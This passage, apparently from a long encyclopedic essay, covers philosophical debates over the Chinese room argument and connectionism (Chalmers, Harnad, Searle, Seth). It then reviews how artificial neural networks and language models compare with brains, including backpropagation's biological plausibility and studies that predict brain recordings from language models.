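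So a pattern is more than an arbitrary label, but this doesn't make (1, 1) a pattern about elephants, because the same network, with the same weights, would work equally well for a lorry, a bicycle, a house and a brick. Swapping patterns causes trouble because it changes which patterns resemble which, and the things in many different sets can resemble one another in the same way. A realistic network would have thousands of patterns and far fewer alternative readings, much as McCarthy argued about long texts. Even then, the resemblances are relations between representations, whereas Chalmers wants each representation to carry its meaning in its own internal structure.

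### Rules at one level, meaning at another

Chalmers expects Searle to repeat that a network is syntactic and that syntax is never sufficient for semantics. Chalmers answers that the brain is syntactic too. Whether a neuron fires depends on properties of the incoming signals that have nothing to do with meaning, and the particles that make up the neuron obey the laws of physics. If following rules at some level ruled out meaning, brains would have none. He concludes that axiom 3 is false as it stands.

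Chalmers's argument refutes a stronger claim than Searle's axiom. The brain does show that a system consisting entirely of rule-following can have content, but Searle claims only that the rules are not *sufficient* for content. He had already granted that brains run programs, and he denied that this is why they think. He can add that the laws of physics describe particular forces and particles, while a program does not specify what it runs on.

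In its place, Chalmers conjectures that syntax at one level is never sufficient for meaning *at that same level*. In the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the rules of grammar apply to words, and the words are also what have meaning, so knowing the rules doesn't reveal the meanings, as in Melnyk's example of Russian. The same is true of a LISP program, because its rules apply to the atoms that are supposed to represent things. In a brain, the rules apply far below the level of concepts, and in a distributed network they apply to the activities of units. The revised axiom therefore counts against classical programs but not against networks or brains.

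Searle could ask why a gap between levels should help, since if shuffling tokens gives them no meaning, it isn't obvious why it should give meaning to large patterns of them. Chalmers admits this would be a mystery, but says we face the same mystery about the brain, whose mechanical parts somehow produce understanding. He claims only that networks are plausible candidates for meaning and that Searle's argument doesn't rule them out.

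### What a defender of symbols can reply

Chalmers also considers a possible defense of classical AI, that a complex expression has internal structure just as a pattern does. He answers that the expression (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) shows how its parts fit together, but nothing in it shows that it is about elephants rather than apples.

Chalmers thinks the most promising reply is that tokens get their meaning from their relations with one another. On this view, known as functional-role semantics, ELEPHANT would mean *elephant* because of how the program uses it together with TRUNK, GRAY and ANIMAL. He says that this is coherent, but that classical AI would then have to give up Newell and Simon's idea that each atomic symbol designates something, because the patterns of interaction among tokens would represent things instead.

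The reply is stronger than he allows, because the case for networks depends on it too. In the elephant example, only the relations between the patterns stayed the same after the change from animals to vehicles. If such relations can help fix what a pattern means, they can presumably do the same for a token. Networks have the additional property that similar things get similar patterns, and Chalmers uses this to reverse Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint. He says that classical symbols reflect how the parts of a thought combine, while distributed patterns can reflect any aspect of its meaning. That is a good reason to expect networks to generalise better, but it doesn't settle whether their patterns mean anything.

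### Microfunctionalism

The philosopher Andy Clark had already defended a related position, microfunctionalism, in *Microcognition* (1989). An ordinary functionalist might say that the belief that it is raining is whatever state makes people take an umbrella when they want to stay dry. A classical program can imitate this with one symbol structure for the belief and another for the desire. Clark thought a mind might require a much finer organisation of units that have no everyday names, so that "belief" and "desire" would only roughly describe what the whole system does. A microfunctionalist can agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand, because a rule book could produce a speaker's answers without the fine organisation that normally produces them. But the microfunctionalist need not agree that it matters what a mind is made of.

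However, Searle would offer to carry out fine organisation by hand, as he would any other organisation. It is also unclear how fine the organisation has to be. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) accepts that a network that matched his own brain molecule for molecule would have a mind, so the two sides disagree only about which of the brain's features a network can lack and still have one.

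Course notes from Rutgers, headed *The radical success of common sense psychology (Fodor 1987)*, list some ways Clark considered for recognising real but nonhuman understanding. One could require the brain's own computational strategies, hope for a future science that recognises alternatives, or look for flexible behaviour across many situations. Microfunctionalism seems to depend on the future science, since requiring the brain's own strategies would rule out everything unfamiliar, and behaviour doesn't reveal a system's internal organisation.

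### The dictionary and the three rooms

Searle's 1993 paper was a reply to Harnad, who agreed with him that no program is sufficient for a mind but disagreed with him about nearly everything else. Harnad had named the symbol grounding problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find characters explained only by other characters, and could look things up forever without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad thinks a computer's symbols are in the same position, because they mean something to the people who read them but lead the computer only to more symbols.

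*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which raises the same issue for language models, contrasts Searle, who attacked both symbolic and connectionist AI, with Harnad, whose problem concerns only symbolic AI. But Harnad (1993), in *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets*, argues that networks don't escape merely by being networks. He imagines three rooms, each of which passes the Turing test in Chinese:

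- In one, a network built from real units does all its computing in parallel.
- In another, a serial computer simulates that network exactly.
- In the last, Searle carries out the simulation by hand.

Searle doesn't understand Chinese, so the serial computer simulating the network doesn't understand it either, at least not because of what it computes. The real network goes through the same computational states as the simulation. If the network nevertheless understood Chinese, the reason would have to be that its parts really work at the same time. Harnad says that nobody has given an argument for why this should matter. Without one, claiming that it matters would be as arbitrary as claiming that silicon is special.

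Harnad's argument improves on the one in *Scientific American* because his rooms match state for state, rather than only computing the same function. He still has to show that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, there is no understanding at all. Normally nobody can check directly whether another system has a mind. But if having a mind depended only on performing the right computation, Searle could memorise the program, perform the computation himself and find out. In his 2001 paper, Harnad calls this method "Searle's Periscope". He concedes that it isn't a proof, because it doesn't rule out a second mind like McCarthy's Man2.

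Chalmers makes the same objection to the dictionary argument, that representations could have grounded meanings even if no computational token does. The words in a dictionary are both computational tokens and representations, so a dictionary models a classical program well but a distributed network poorly.

### The robot reply

According to the robot reply, a computer with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett, Fodor and Margaret Boden among the philosophers who have endorsed versions of this reply. In 1980 Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and he still only matches symbols by their shapes.

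Harnad thinks this answer fails. He imagines a robot looking at a statue of the Buddha. If Searle receives only the camera's output, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so the fact that he doesn't see the statue proves nothing. If he also does the camera's job by looking at the statue, he sees it. Turning light into signals is a physical process, and a computer simulation of it can't respond to a real statue. Harnad therefore proposes a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything a person can, both in the world and in typed conversation. Searle's argument would not apply to a machine that passed this test.

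In this plan, networks learn which features of the sensory input distinguish horses from other things, and they attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. The system can then combine names that already have a meaning, so it could recognise its first zebra from the description "horse with stripes". Harnad thinks that networks are well suited to this task but that some other learning method might work instead. He calls them "just a candidate component" in the subtitle of *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993). On his view, a system escapes the Chinese room through its sensors, whether or not its processing is distributed.

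Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, gives networks more credit. She agrees with Searle that a network cut off from the world understands nothing, and would connect all its inputs and outputs to sensors and moving parts. But she thinks it also matters where a system's categories come from. A programmer who wants a classical learning program to tell teacups from mugs usually chooses the relevant features in advance, such as the thickness of the china and the size of the handle. A network can discover useful features by itself, and these may not correspond to anything a person would think of.

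The robot reply has a problem that better sensors can't solve. Chalmers points out that the kind of meaning Searle has in mind doesn't depend on the surroundings. Searle wrote in 1980 that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the same mental states, although most of his beliefs would be false. If that is right, a link to real hamburgers can't be what gives a thought its content. Many philosophers reject Searle's view of content, but anyone who accepts it should find Harnad's sensors irrelevant. Chalmers thinks a full theory of meaning may have two parts, one about internal structure and one about links to the world.

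### Searle's trilemma

Searle replied to Harnad that "what goes for the room goes for the robot". He complained that Harnad had added sensors to block the Chinese room argument, not because of anything known about how brains produce thought. He also asked what "grounding" meant, arguing that the word adds nothing if it means that a symbol has content and is irrelevant if it means something else.

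Harnad answered that much of the nervous system deals with sensing and moving, so his choice of sensors wasn't arbitrary. But he conceded a great deal about what "grounding" means. He believes that only conscious thoughts really mean anything, and he allows that the states of a robot that passed his test might still be only *interpretable* as meaningful. He thinks neither evidence nor logic could settle whether they were more than that. His robot therefore escapes Searle's argument, but it isn't guaranteed to understand anything.

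Searle then asked connectionists what makes two networks the same network, and considered three answers:

- They perform the same computation. The man in the room can then perform it too, without understanding.
- They have the same formal arrangement of parts, whatever the parts are made of. A gymnasium full of people can have that arrangement, and Searle thinks it out of the question that it would do what a brain does.
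- They share physical features such as voltages. Such a network might have a mind, but that is a question for neurobiology and no longer about computation.

Searle supported his answer about formal arrangements by imagining a gym that simulates the effects of cocaine, with messenger boys as neurotransmitters and witches as the drug. He asked whether anyone would say that the gym felt high. Harnad called this a red herring because nobody had proposed networks as models of what drugs do.

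Chalmers and Clark would both choose the formal arrangement, if that means the pattern in which the parts affect one another. Searle's answer to this option is weak. He says it fails "for empirical reasons", but he cites no results and offers only the Chinese gym thought experiment. In 1990 he had called axiom 3 a logical truth, which would have made evidence unnecessary. If it is an empirical question whether the right arrangement is enough, the Churchlands were right that only research can answer it.

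### What would make a pattern mean something

A connectionist who wants to show that networks can understand, and not just that Searle hasn't proved they can't, needs to explain what makes a pattern about one thing and not another. Sensors would help with the elephant network. If a camera produced the pattern (1, 1) whenever an elephant walked past, we would have a reason to read it as "elephant" and not "lorry". But a good statue of an elephant might produce it too. We would like to call that a mistake, but we could also say that (1, 1) means "elephant or statue of an elephant" and that the network was correct.

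The training examples include the right answers, so (1, 1) is a mistake in front of a statue if the trainer labelled statues differently from elephants. But then the trainer has decided what counts as correct, and the pattern, like the characters in the dictionary, gets its meaning from someone who already understands the word "elephant".

Harnad suggests a standard that doesn't depend on a trainer. An animal that miscategorizes things suffers for it, for example by eating a poisonous mushroom, and he thinks our own categories need to be judged only by consequences that exist and matter to us. Smolensky similarly tied correct representation to a system's success in meeting its goals. This works well for animals, which can go hungry or die, but NETtalk had no goals of its own, and its mispronunciations mattered only to the researchers.

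## Causal powers, simulation and duplication

Brains manage to mean things, and if Searle is right, they don't do it just by running programs. He credits their causal powers, by which he means whatever physical capacities of brains produce mental states. To the three axioms behind conclusion 1, that programs are not sufficient for minds, Searle adds a fourth and draws three more conclusions:

- Axiom 4: brains cause minds.
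- Conclusion 2: any other system that can cause minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
- Conclusion 3: any artefact that produces mental phenomena must duplicate the specific causal powers of brains, and it cannot do that just by running a formal program.
- Conclusion 4: brains do not produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

Searle illustrates axiom 4, that brains cause minds, with thirst. Neurons firing in the hypothalamus cause at least some kinds of thirst, and the peptide angiotensin II makes them fire. Few of his opponents would object to this. A functionalist can accept the axiom and add that brains cause minds through their organisation, because the axiom does not specify which features of the brain do the causing.

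Conclusion 2 is less demanding than it sounds. It requires only that a machine with a mind match what brains achieve, by whatever mechanism, which is close to a tautology. Searle compares it to requiring that an electric engine have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. Power is torque multiplied by speed of rotation, so an electric engine that turns twice as fast with half the torque delivers the same power without burning fuel. The conclusion may even be slightly too strong, since a weaker engine still moves the car, and a machine with a very simple mind might need much less causal power than a human brain has.

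The word "specific" in conclusion 3 is ambiguous. If the specific power of a brain is the power to produce a mind, the first half of the conclusion just repeats conclusion 2. If it is the power to do so with neurons and peptides, nothing in the argument supports the conclusion, since an electric engine can drive a car without duplicating combustion. Searle must intend the first reading, because he thinks a silicon mind may be possible. But he encourages the second when he writes that the brain's "specific biochemical properties" enable it to cause consciousness. That brains use these properties doesn't show that every mind needs them, just as a petrol engine's use of spark plugs doesn't show that every car needs them.

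The rest follows from conclusion 1. If running some program were enough to give a machine the power to cause a mind, running it would be enough for a mind. The second half of conclusion 3 and the whole of conclusion 4 are therefore exactly as secure as axiom 3. The word "solely" in conclusion 4 still leaves programs a large role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Fodor, who defended a version of the robot reply, agreed in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough by itself for having beliefs.

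### Digesting pizza and adding numbers

Searle distinguishes simulation from duplication to answer the objection that a computer could simulate the brain's peptides. He accepts that a program could model the hypothalamus accurately, down to the last synapse. But a model of petrol burning in an engine wouldn't move a car, and a model of a stomach wouldn't digest a pizza. He suspects that people expect minds to be different because of a leftover dualism, which makes them think of the mind as something formal and abstract rather than as a biological process.

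But his examples are all of one kind. Digestion is by definition something that happens to food, and a simulation contains no food. A commenter in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* agrees that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but asks whether a simulated calculator adds and multiplies. It seems to, since a program that models every circuit in a calculator as it works out 12 × 12 arrives at 144, which is as good an answer as the calculator's.

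Chalmers has a general rule for telling these cases apart. A simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how a system's parts are functionally organised. Adding meets this condition, but digestion doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a harder case, an artificial heart, which could be a simulation of a heart or a heart made of different materials. It pumps real blood, so it seems to be a heart, but then it is more like Searle's electric engine than like a program.

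Searle denies that even a calculator literally adds. He says that the difference between simulation and duplication matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and that we do the adding by using them. They have a point, because getting the right answer is different from thinking about numbers, and it isn't obvious that a simulation does more than get the right answer.

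In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) instead draws the line between intelligence and consciousness. He treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may actually be intelligent, just as computers do, in a sense, play chess. He thinks consciousness is not mainly a matter of doing, so a simulation of the brain's mechanisms is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness.

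That condition is correct, and it weakens both sides' favourite examples. Critics must refute strong AI before they can fairly use the digestion comparison, and defenders must establish it before they can fairly use the calculator. People sometimes reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, which, as Seth notes, assumes that simulated people feel things.

Searle's example of thirst shows how hard it is to classify mental states this way. A robot could store the level of angiotensin II as a number and look for water when the number rose. The robot would be thirsty if thirst is whatever state makes an animal look for water, but if thirst is a feeling, the number might only simulate it, as a computer can simulate a pizza without making one.

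### Which powers are relevant

Churchland and Churchland are willing to accept that an artificial mind would need the brain's relevant causal powers, but they ask which ones those are. Brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot, to harbour slow viruses such as kuru, and to turn yellow when stained with horseradish peroxidase. Demanding all of these would be like demanding that an aeroplane lay eggs. A diagram in their article shows seven scales of organisation in the nervous system, from molecules about a billionth of a metre across to the whole system at about a metre. They say that only research can determine how closely a machine must copy the nervous system.

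The question is still open in much the same form. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical in each. It treats theories that require a particular material as placing limits on what can realise the organisation described at those levels.

The Churchlands thought Searle was hinting that a machine would have to copy every level of the brain, including the biochemistry. They considered this requirement almost surely too strong. Searle had left open whether a mind needs living tissue, so any such hint was only in his emphasis. Their evidence came from Carver Mead's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, which had built an artificial retina and cochlea on silicon chips. The circuits followed the anatomy and physiology of the cat's retina and the barn owl's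 cochlea, and the Churchlands reported that the chips' output was "dramatically similar" to that of the real organs.

A retina detects light and also picks out contrasts. Mead's chip picked out contrasts with a grid of resistors. Current spread through the grid until the voltage at each point settled at an average of the light nearby, so the chip needed no program to take the average. It then put out the difference between this average and the light at the point itself.

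Mead's chips contained no neurochemicals, so neurochemicals are not necessary for producing these outputs. But the Churchlands concede that the artificial retina doesn't see anything, because it has no artificial thalamus or cortex to send its output to. They also concede that nobody knew whether such work could lead to a whole artificial brain. Mead had shown that silicon can reproduce the retina's power to turn light into a certain pattern of signals. Searle could easily accept this, since nobody thinks a retina by itself understands anything.

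Mead's chips slightly support Searle's argument. The Churchlands stress that the chips responded to real light and real sound, and were "not mere simulations in a minicomputer", so they too distinguish modelling a retina from building one. Mead's retina is an electric engine in Searle's sense, a device that gets the same result by other physical means, as conclusion 2 allows.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

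Zenon Pylyshyn's 1980 thought experiment concerns the whole brain, not just the retina. He imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that each have exactly the same inputs and outputs as the cell they replace. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so they and the person behave as before. Pylyshyn took Searle's view to imply that the person would go on talking normally but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

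Chalmers made this into an argument by asking how the mind would disappear as neurons were replaced one by one. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron out of some 86 billion would destroy a whole mind. If it faded, the person would have only faint experiences halfway through but would insist that they were as vivid as ever, and would be badly wrong about them while reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the mind would survive.

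The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version that brings in the Chinese room. Otto has a disease that makes his neurons fail, and surgeons install a radio-controlled artificial neuron beside each one that does. When signals reach an artificial neuron, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle consults his program and works valves and switches, which makes the artificial neuron release its neurotransmitter. As the disease progresses, Searle takes over more and more of Otto's brain, though he has never heard of Otto. If Otto spoke Chinese before he fell ill, he still gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle doesn't understand them, but that seems to have little to do with whether Otto does.

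In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines that doctors put silicon chips into his brain because he is going blind, and he finds several outcomes conceivable. His mental life might continue as before, or it might continue while his body became paralysed. Or his experience might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same, so that he tried to shout that he was blind and heard his own voice calmly reporting a red object. He concludes that behaviour and mental life can each occur without the other, and that the outcome would depend only on what the chips can cause.

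The last of these outcomes conflicts with Searle's own view of what causes mental events. His horror at going blind would be a mental event, so something in his brain would have to cause it. But his remaining neurons receive the same signals and fire in the same way as they would in a healthy brain, where they cause no horror. The chips can't cause it either, if he is right that they lack the necessary powers.

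He would do better to say that the patient notices nothing. Seth reports a similar objection from Ned Block, who thinks the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, it would change as the operation went on, and Seth adds that the patient's experience could change without the patient experiencing the change. The patient would then be wrong about his own mind in the way Chalmers finds incredible, but that is not a contradiction.

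Seth also doubts that the operation could get started, since no chip may be able to do exactly what a neuron does. In an example he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, some neurons signal with nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In another example, some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip wouldn't need this protection, but its neighbours respond to those signals, so it would still have to send them at the right moments. To do so, it would have to keep track of the metabolism that the original neuron would have had.

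A program could presumably do that, at least approximately, so the example makes replacement harder without showing that the metabolism has to be real. Seth replies that we can't learn much about our world by imagining things that its laws probably rule out. This objection is reasonable, but Searle can't easily use it, because his own thought experiment also imagines something impossible, a man who holds a conversation in Chinese by following a rule book.

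### Biological naturalism after Searle

Searle called his position biological naturalism. He held that lower-level processes in the brain cause conscious states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain. Seth uses the name for the stronger claim that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Seth's argument is about consciousness, not meaning, but it offers an answer to the Churchlands' question about which causal powers are relevant.

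Seth notes that engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware. He finds no such division in a brain, where metabolism, diffusing chemicals and perhaps electromagnetic fields all affect how neurons fire. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes his point that a computation would stay the same even if a million years passed between two of its steps. Living things usually can't wait that long. They also constantly rebuild their own parts and boundaries, which Seth contrasts with a factory that makes cars but doesn't make itself.

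Seth connects these properties with consciousness through predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions concern the body's internal condition and mainly help keep the body alive. Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad. He argues that the same kind of regulation extends down to single cells, and that reducing prediction errors and maintaining a metabolism may in some physical sense be the same process. If so, a mind needs a life that can go badly, which is what Harnad thought gave an animal's categories their point.

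Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of biological naturalism but thinks relying on such an ambitious form of predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn".

Critics reply mainly by questioning the properties themselves. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Mead's chips, for instance, already worked with continuous currents in real time. Self-production is more likely to be unique to living things, but it is harder to see why a thought or a feeling should require it. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) objects that biological naturalists often leave it unclear which property animals have and computers lack, and why it matters. Seth tries to explain why it matters by linking feeling to survival,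 so his case depends heavily on a link that Godfrey-Smith doubts.

Seth admits his case is "not watertight" and may be wrong altogether. He points out that every system we know to be conscious is alive, and thinks this makes his view no more speculative than the view that computation is enough for consciousness. But those systems are all also made of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't think carbon is required.

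## How far artificial neural networks resemble brains

Seth looks for what matters about brains in their metabolism, whereas Churchland and Churchland looked in their anatomy. They listed three ways in which nervous systems differ from conventional computers. First, signals pass along millions of pathways at once. Second, the basic unit, the neuron, is fairly simple and responds in a graded way, firing faster as its input grows. Third, when one group of neurons sends fibres to another, the second group often sends fibres back, so the brain's activity depends on its own earlier activity as well as on input from the senses.

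*Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* points out that today's language models descend from the networks of the 1980s. The table compares these models with brains on the Churchlands' three features and five others.

| | Brain | Large language model | Chips it usually runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many operations at once | Yes | Yes within a layer, but the layers work in turn | Yes, thousands of multiplications at once |
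| Simple units with graded responses | Graded, but less simple than they seemed | Yes | No physical units, only stored numbers |
| Returning connections | Very many | Almost none, though each output word becomes part of the next input | The wiring doesn't follow the network's |
| Spikes | Yes | No | No |
| Neurotransmitters | Many kinds | No counterpart | No |
| Learning during use | All the time | Weights usually stay fixed after training | Possible but expensive |
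| Power | About 20 watts | Depends on the chips | Often 700 watts or more for one chip |
| A body | Yes | Usually not | No |

Artificial neural networks resemble brains most closely in their parallelism. A language model can process all the words of a question together, while a listener hears them one at a time. But the model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and each piece must pass through all the layers in order.

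Artificial neural networks differ most from brains in their feedback connections. In the cortex, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. In a language model, a later layer can influence an earlier one only through the word the model has just produced, which then comes back as input. Some other networks do have internal loops, so this difference applies to the most successful design and not to networks in general.

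### Spikes and graded responses

The Churchlands called the neuron's response graded although each spike is all-or-nothing. A standard simplified neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, shows how both can be true. Its voltage *V*, measured from its resting level, rises with the input *I* and leaks away again:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *I*.

When *V* reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and *V* drops back to zero. With a constant input greater than θ, the time between spikes is

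*T* = τ ln(*I* ÷ (*I* − θ)).

Suppose a model neuron has a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds and a firing threshold θ of 15 millivolts. A steady input of 14 millivolts never makes it fire, while inputs of 16, 20 and 30 millivolts make it fire about 18, 36 and 72 times a second. An artificial unit's activity can represent this firing rate but not the timing of individual spikes. Two neurons that each fire 36 times a second might fire together or alternately. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) note in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, that such timing can carry information.

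Real neurons are also more complicated than this model. Their dendrites, the branching input fibres, process signals locally before combining them. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce how one detailed simulated cortical neuron responds to its inputs. The Churchlands' description of the neuron as "comparatively simple" is therefore outdated.

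### Why backpropagation is hard to find in cortex

Backpropagation trains nearly all large networks. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that brains were unlikely to learn this way. Backpropagation calculates a hidden unit's error signal from the errors of later units, the weights of the connections leading to them and the slope of the hidden unit's output curve. A neuron would have trouble getting any of this information.

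Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, so backpropagation in a brain would need separate fibres to carry the errors back. The strengths of those fibres would have to match the strengths of the forward connections for the error signals to be correct, and nobody has found a mechanism that copies them. This is called the weight transport problem. A synapse also has direct access only to the activity of the two cells it joins and the chemicals around it, while the error signal depends on everything further along the network. And a spike either happens or doesn't, so it has no useful slope for calculating the errors.

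The timing also differs. During training, a network finishes its forward pass and stores every unit's activity before it sends errors back. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out that brains run continuously, without separate phases for using what they know and for learning.

Feedback alignment avoids weight transport by sending the errors back through fixed random weights. During training, the forward weights change until the random feedback pushes the hidden units in roughly the right direction. Al Mubasher and Awad cite results in which it reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a large test of classifying photographs.

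In 1994, John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed a way to make a network's return weights match its forward weights without copying them. The two sets of weights start out different, but each matching pair receives the same correction at every step, and both weights also shrink slightly. The corrections leave the difference between the two weights unchanged, while the shrinking reduces it. If each weight shrinks by 1% per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). A large image network trained this way had an error rate of 23.9% on ImageNet, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. The brain would still need a way to deliver precise error signals.

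Other learning rules are based on neuroscientists' observations. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the receiving neuron fires first. A network of 6,400 excitatory neurons that learned by this rule recognised 95% of handwritten digits correctly. The rule by itself gives a synapse no information about whether its change helped the whole network.

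A chemical such as dopamine might supply that information by signalling a reward to many synapses at once. In a method called e-prop, each synapse keeps a fading trace of recent activity, and a later signal converts the trace into a weight change. Networks trained with e-prop have learned to recognise speech sounds and play the video game Pong, though not as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) suggests that feedback connections and such chemicals could together determine which synapses change. But *Diffusing Blame* (2026) reports that nobody had demonstrated the reward-based learning rules with deep networks on standard tests of continuous movement.

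Al Mubasher and Awad found no alternative to backpropagation that avoids all its biologically implausible assumptions and still works at the largest scales. A brain might still approximate the result of backpropagation without following the procedure. Under restrictive conditions, a network whose neurons predict one another's activity and correct the errors locally makes the same weight changes as backpropagation.

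### Predicting brain recordings from language models

Researchers have also compared networks and brains by recording from both. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, describe the usual method:

1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner or implanted electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The language model receives the same text, and the researchers save the activities of one of its layers. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, each layer gives 1,600 numbers per word or piece of a word.
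3. A brain scan is too slow to separate single words, so the researchers combine the numbers for each sentence, for instance by averaging them.
4. Using part of the data, they find the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts the activity at each place in the brain.
5. They test the prediction on the rest of the data and repeat the process for every layer.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict brain activity in three sets of recordings. In one set, GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variation, which is the variation that a model could predict given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. Untrained models with random weights did surprisingly well, which the researchers took to suggest that the architecture itself might be brainlike.

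*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) contrasted deep language models with theories in which explicit rules combine nouns and verbs. The Churchlands had drawn much the same contrast between networks and classical AI, but the 2022 paper used brain recordings as evidence.

### What produces the high scores

Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same three sets of recordings and found that the main results of the 2021 study did not hold up. That study had assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could be split between the two. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can therefore score well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar.

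To show this, they built a model that contains no information about the words. It gives each sentence a list of numbers similar to the lists for nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to the lists for sentences in other passages. With the random division, this model predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held out whole passages, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

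They then asked how much of the remaining success simple features could explain. If *R*² is the share of variation that a set of features predicts, the part of the language model's success that the simple features account for is

1 − (*R*²(both together) − *R*²(simple features)) ÷ *R*²(language model).

In a hypothetical example, the language model alone predicts 5% of the variation, the simple features alone predict 4.7%, and both together predict 5.5%. Adding the language model to the simple features therefore improves the prediction by 0.8 percentage points. That is 16% of the 5% the model predicts alone, so the simple features account for the other 84%.

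The real figures were similar:

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's success they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of 10 people reading passages | Sentence position, number of words, fixed word meanings | Over 85% |
| Electrodes in 5 people reading sentences | Word position | Over 80% |
| Scans of 5 people hearing stories | Position in the story, number of words | Nearly 100% |

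Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98% of an untrained GPT-2 XL's success in predicting brain activity, so its score is no evidence that the architecture is brainlike. Among models that take context into account, the link between how well they predicted words and how well they predicted brain activity disappeared.

Simple features can predict brain activity even when the brain is doing something complex. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, perhaps because the reader is building up a meaning. A counter that goes from one to eight predicts the rise without representing the meaning. Hadidi and colleagues also limit their criticism to these three datasets, which are small and use short texts. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had divided its data at random. Larger studies with longer stories often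 find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

Even that link would have more than one possible explanation. It might exist because brains also work by predicting the next word. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes instead that learning to predict words makes a model discover features that are useful for many purposes, including the brain's. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) compares these explanations by measuring how rich each layer's features are and how well the layer predicts the next word, and favors abstraction as the explanation.

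Like the 2021 comparison, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that word position matters. Brain correlations were significantly lower in every class of model when the representations lacked information about it.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, June 2026) tested eight small language models at predicting neural activity against stricter controls, such as random features of the same size and text with its words shuffled. The models often beat simple baselines, but in the two datasets where Jia counted them, only 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and measure (about 16%) met the stricter standard. The models also reproduced the pattern of responses across recording sites no better than the best controls did.

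In the newest study, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) searched for the smallest part of a model's representation that predicts brain activity as well as the whole does. They needed only 1–3% of the dimensions, about 20 on average for recordings of people listening to a podcast. Much the same part worked for people whose data they had left out, so the match isn't specific to one person's brain. This part also differed from the directions in which the model's own activity varies most. Most of what the model represents may have no counterpart in the recordings, though noise in the recordings might also hide some of the match.

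*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses language models explained badly mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Extra training on text about those subjects improved GPT-2 XL's predictions. The model therefore closed at least part of the gap without a body, although a lack of experience with people and objects would be one natural explanation for the gap.

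Correlations alone cannot show that two systems work alike. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to a study in which the length of a model's written reasoning predicted how long people spent on the same problems.

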